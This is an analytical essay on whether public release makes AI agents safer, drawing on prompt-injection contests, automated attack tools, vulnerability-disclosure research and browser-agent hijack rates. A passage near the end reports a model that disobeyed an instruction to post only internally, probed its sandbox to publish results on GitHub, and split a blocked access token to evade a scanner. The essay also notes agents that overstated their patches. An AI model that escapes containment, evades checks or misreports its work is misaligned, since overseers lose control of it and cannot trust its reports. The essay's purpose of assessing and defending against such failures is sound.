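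About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the models, scenarios and rules were different, so the similar rates don't show that agents made no progress. The second contest also favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess or find out.

The contests support the claim that outsiders find attacks that laboratories miss, and each successful attack took $3 to $5 in prize money. But they are weak evidence that a developer must release an agent to learn about its flaws. The tools and data in the 2025 contest were simulated, and several of the models had not yet been released. Developers can get this exposure to outside attackers before launch, without putting customers at risk.

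Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. If participants had been running out of attacks, later attempts should have succeeded less often, so this suggests that a few weeks of attacks don't come close to exhausting an agent's weaknesses. It isn't proof, because participants also became more skilled, and the count excluded only exact duplicates, so slightly reworded versions of one attack could count several times.

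The organisers have since repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the AI developer that published the report, is also co-sponsoring a three-week competition with large prizes for attacks on production agents. This competition should be more realistic, because a production agent includes the software around the model as well as the model.

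A developer can also automate testing and give the testers its source code, which most attackers of a commercial product don't have. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a testing system with two AI agents. The first searches the code for a route from something an attacker controls, such as an uploaded document, to a dangerous operation, such as deleting a file. The second tries the route on a running copy of the product and revises the attack when it fails. Separate software, rather than the agent itself, then checks whether the attack worked.

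AgentXploit succeeded 59.3% of the time on 72 known flaws from 12 open-source agent projects. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same underlying model, succeeded 38.4% of the time, or 46.3% with the same token budget as AgentXploit. More than a third of AgentXploit's advantage therefore came from using more tokens. One project supplied 22 of the flaws and was apparently easier than most. AgentXploit succeeded on 24 of the other 50 flaws in the run that Liang and colleagues broke down by project.

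AgentXploit is useful but far from complete protection. It missed about four in ten flaws that people had already found, and the test can't measure how many unknown flaws it would miss. AgentXploit used GPT-5.1-Codex, so a similar system built on a current model would probably do better.

The best argument for real exposure is that criminals invent new goals as well as new methods, so public release may still reveal attacks that no tester thought to look for. Contest organisers decide in advance which actions count as harmful. The ClawHub add-on that steered users towards banks paying its publisher a commission would have been hard to find in a contest, because each recommendation could look reasonable.

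### Whether publicity gets flaws fixed

Schneier's claim that publicity makes vendors act has good support. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. An earlier working paper, *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004), found that open-source projects patched faster than other vendors and that large vendors were more responsive.

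The effect is harder to see in the raw data. The blog Shape of Code (2016) used the same researchers' data to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched, and argued that the curves contradict the popular belief that public pressure speeds up patching. A raw comparison can mislead if the flaws that become public early are also harder to fix. Still, the size of the effect probably depends on how researchers adjust for such differences.

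Disclosure can also help attackers. The 2004 paper found that it made attacks more frequent, though they declined over time. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, examined this more closely. They used traffic from 14 decoy machines, recorded in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 flaws. The results depended on what the public already knew:

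- Attacks on a secret flaw slowly increased until publication and then fell rapidly.
- When a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell at first but gradually rose again.
- When a vendor patched a flaw that the public didn't know about, attacks spiked and then gradually declined.

The spike suggests that attackers learned about the flaws from the patches. The evidence is thin, because no observation period had more than 38 secret flaws and decoys record only attempts. But the problem is likely to be worse now that programs such as exploit_agent can turn patches into exploits.

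*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was stronger when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. If this pattern still holds, full disclosure has become more harmful as the number of new CVEs has grown.

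Publishing a working attack is harder to justify than publishing a description of the flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute study of 473 exploited flaws. In that study, exploit code released before a patch gave criminals a head start but did not make companies fix the problem more urgently.

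Public pressure could help make agents safer when a vendor has the staff to fix a flaw but chooses not to. It is much less useful when the maintainers are overloaded volunteers. It can't produce a complete fix for prompt injection, though it may persuade a vendor to reduce the agent's permissions.

### Whether software improves as people find flaws

Software may not become much safer even when vendors patch it promptly. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) examined reports of flaws in four operating systems and could not rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate. A program may contain so many flaws that removing a few hundred makes little difference to an attacker looking for another.

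Rescorla also worked out when it pays to disclose a flaw. Let p be the probability that attackers would later discover it by themselves. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow public disclosure, and C_priv the extra cost if a small group of attackers exploits it secretly first. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If public attacks would cost $1 million and secret ones $250,000, disclosing a flaw reduces expected losses only if the chance that someone else would find it exceeds 80%. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, so that chance is low in a program with a huge number of flaws.

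AI changes this calculation in at least two ways. Anthropic reports that other people are increasingly rediscovering the flaws it finds, which raises p. The developer of a hosted agent can also fix a flaw on its own servers before telling anyone, which may bring C_pub close to zero. If it does, reporting such a flaw to the developer is worthwhile even if attackers probably won't find it. Neither change helps much with self-hosted agents if most users install the patch late.

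In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter found clearer improvement in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritise security. They traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it and looked at those already present in May 1998. People reported 58 of these flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the data and estimated that the average wait for the next report grew from about 20 days to 42.

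The improvement was slow. Half of the original flaws that people reported took at least 2.6 years to be reported, and the model implies that about a third of all the original flaws were still undiscovered at the end. Ozment's earlier analysis, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had suggested a faster decline. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the drop may reflect a loss of interest.

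Later evidence mostly supports them. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became more secure, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

These improvements depend on keeping old code. At the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, 61% of OpenBSD's lines had not changed since 1998, so repairs to the old code continued to protect users. The software around an agent's model can improve in the same way if its developer doesn't keep rewriting it. The model itself is different because developers replace it often, and a new one may have new weaknesses.

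Developers can use attacks on old models to find weaknesses in a new one before release. After the 2025 contest, its organisers collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. For most of the models, ten tries per scenario produced a violation in nearly every scenario. Attackers can reuse old attacks too, so early exposure also gives criminals practice for later systems.

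### A test of AI-written repairs

Developers increasingly use AI to write patches, so it matters how well those patches withstand further attacks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. A defending agent tried to repair the program, and an attacking agent that could read the changes tried to defeat the repair. When both agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

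The 117 rounds were not independent trials, so their results don't show that a new AI-written patch has a 98% chance of failing. Both the agents' sessions and the changed software carried over from round to round, so a defender that misunderstood the flaw at the start might repeat the mistake and lose all five rounds because of one error. A single environment also supplied 49 of the rounds.

An attacker could also "win" without breaking in, because the defender won only if the program could still be built, kept its normal functions and resisted attack. A patch that blocked the attack but stopped customers from logging in counted as a win for the attacker. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, so the number of true break-ins is unknown. In at least one of the five, the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it.

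In a separate, more direct measurement, Heldt and colleagues looked at periods of the defender's work in which the original attack had stopped working and the code stayed the same between tests. Another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 such periods, or 18%. Some periods involved unfinished repairs, and several could come from the same session, so the 18% isn't a failure rate for finished patches either. But it shows that a developer shouldn't declare a flaw fixed just because the first attack no longer works.

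The usual test of a patch, whether it stops the original attack, is easier to pass. On 209 publicly known flaws, three AI systems produced patches that passed it in 57% to 85% of cases. The agents also overestimated their own work. In a sample of 12 repairs that an agent had described as complete, all to the nonpublic programs, nine got less than full marks. A company that counts patches without attacking them again will probably overestimate how much it has learned from exposure. Project Glasswing's patch counts don't show how many of the patches would survive a determined attacker.

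### How much browser agents have improved

Developers have made browser agents considerably harder to hijack. When Anthropic began its trial of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of its test cases without the new defences and in 11.2% with them. On four types of attack specific to browsers, the defences cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker combining techniques known to work succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about 1% of the time.

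These are the developer's own figures from different tests, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% isn't a measured trend. Even a rate of zero may not hold against attackers who adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which such attackers easily got past a defence whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded. A fixed set of attacks measures how well the agent resists what the developer already knows about, but a real attacker who fails can rewrite the text and try again.

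Some of the improvement seems to hold against people who adapt. Participants in the successor contest could see how the agent responded and change their approach, yet they succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, one seventeenth of the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference must have come from the models' design or training, but the contest doesn't show how much of it came from earlier exposure to real attackers. Developers can also harden agents using their own attacks, as OpenAI did when it hardened Atlas with the help of an automated attacker it had built.

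A lower success rate helps most when each attempt is expensive or risky. If a thief has to email one company's finance director, cutting the rate from 10% to 1% means the thief must send ten times as many emails on average to succeed, and someone will probably notice. If the thief can put the same text on a web page that 100,000 agents will read, even a 1% success rate would give 1,000 victims.

### When the first release is already powerful

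OpenAI's argument is strongest when the first system is weak and has few users. Suppose attackers will exploit some flaw in an agent whenever it first reaches the public. If an early version has 10,000 users, they might lose $1 each, or $10,000 in total. If the first release is instead a later version with a million users and access to their bank accounts, they might lose $10 each, or $10 million. Early release is then worthwhile if the developer has more than a 0.1% chance of learning from it how to prevent the later loss.

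Now suppose the first version already has a million users, its successor will have two million, and an attack on either would cost each user $10. Early exposure then reduces expected losses only if the chance of preventing the later loss exceeds 50%. That is much harder to achieve, because the developer has to notice the attack, understand it and produce a fix that still works on the next model.

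First releases are increasingly like the second example. A company that adds an agent to a popular product can reach millions of people in a day, and even an amateur project can spread as fast as OpenClaw did. Abilities can also increase sharply from one model to the next, as they did from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Watching people misuse the older model would have been limited preparation for the newer one.

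OpenAI recognises these limits, saying that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive. It says it may restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or constrained settings, or keep the model private and release only tools or technologies the model has developed. Iterative deployment as OpenAI describes it is therefore compatible with staging.

The argument is weakest for attacks carried out with an agent, where early release can recreate the problem Schneier describes. The developer learns from each misuse, while outsiders bear the losses. Even if the developer responds extremely well, that doesn't restore the victim's data.

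### Whether a small stage is enough exposure

Supporters of staging can reply that a small, supervised release is itself a form of exposure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such release. The company let some employees use a new model that could work by itself for long periods, and monitored what it did. The model showed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed.

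In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which called for a submission on GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), found one and published the results. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. Previous models had usually given up when they met such restrictions.

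OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

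This is strong evidence that a small stage can reveal problems that tests miss, though it comes from the company's own report. The stage still did some harm. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. If the submission had contained stolen customer data instead of a training trick, closing it would have been too late to contain the leak.

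A small deployment stage still has few motivated attackers. The long-running model misbehaved during ordinary work, so employees could discover the problem by using the model. They are much less likely to discover a prompt injection vulnerability this way, because they have no reason to plant hostile text for the agent to read.

Paid testers can fill part of this gap if the developer lets them choose their own goals, since a list of forbidden actions would miss new kinds of fraud. The developer can also give them accounts with fake money and documents, connected to the same software customers use. Even then, testers may stop once they earn the prize, while a criminal whose method works will repeat it and try to avoid detection. The developer will learn about some of this behaviour only after release, so it still needs to monitor the full launch closely.

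### Conditions for exposure to help

Exposure makes a system safer only if the developer can see the attacks, understand them and deliver fixes that survive new ones. The harm in the meantime also has to be small enough to accept and, if possible, to reverse. Different kinds of release meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Release | What the developer can learn and fix | Who bears the early harm | Likely effect |
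|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted browser agent that can read public pages but can't log in, pay or send messages | It can see the text the agent read and update every user at once | A few users, who mostly get wrong answers | Makes the agent safer |
| Hosted agent with full access to email and payments | The same, but harmful actions can look like normal ones | Users, who may lose money or private data | Makes it safer only after strong testing and with a small first stage |
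| Self-hosted agent with an open marketplace | It depends on outside reports and on users installing updates | Early users, including those who never update | Makes it safer slowly and at a high cost |
| Hosted model with advanced hacking skills | It can study misuse and close accounts, but can't patch the victims' software | People who don't use the model | Improves the safeguards, but may harm many outsiders |
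| Open-weight model with the same skills | It sees little of the misuse and can't withdraw copies | People who don't use the model | Mostly harmful, unless defenders make faster use of it than attackers |

A developer can move an agent up this table by changing the release. For example, removing the agent's ability to send money makes mistakes less harmful, and recording what it read makes attacks easier to understand. Delaying the release is less useful if the developer only repeats old tests in the meantime.

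Before each wider release, the developer can bring in new attackers and measure how many attempts they need to hijack the agent. Each group of attackers should have roughly the same skill and budget, and enough time to adapt to the latest defences. If the number of attempts rises from round to round, the agent is getting harder to attack. Otherwise, a wider release will mainly increase the number of victims.
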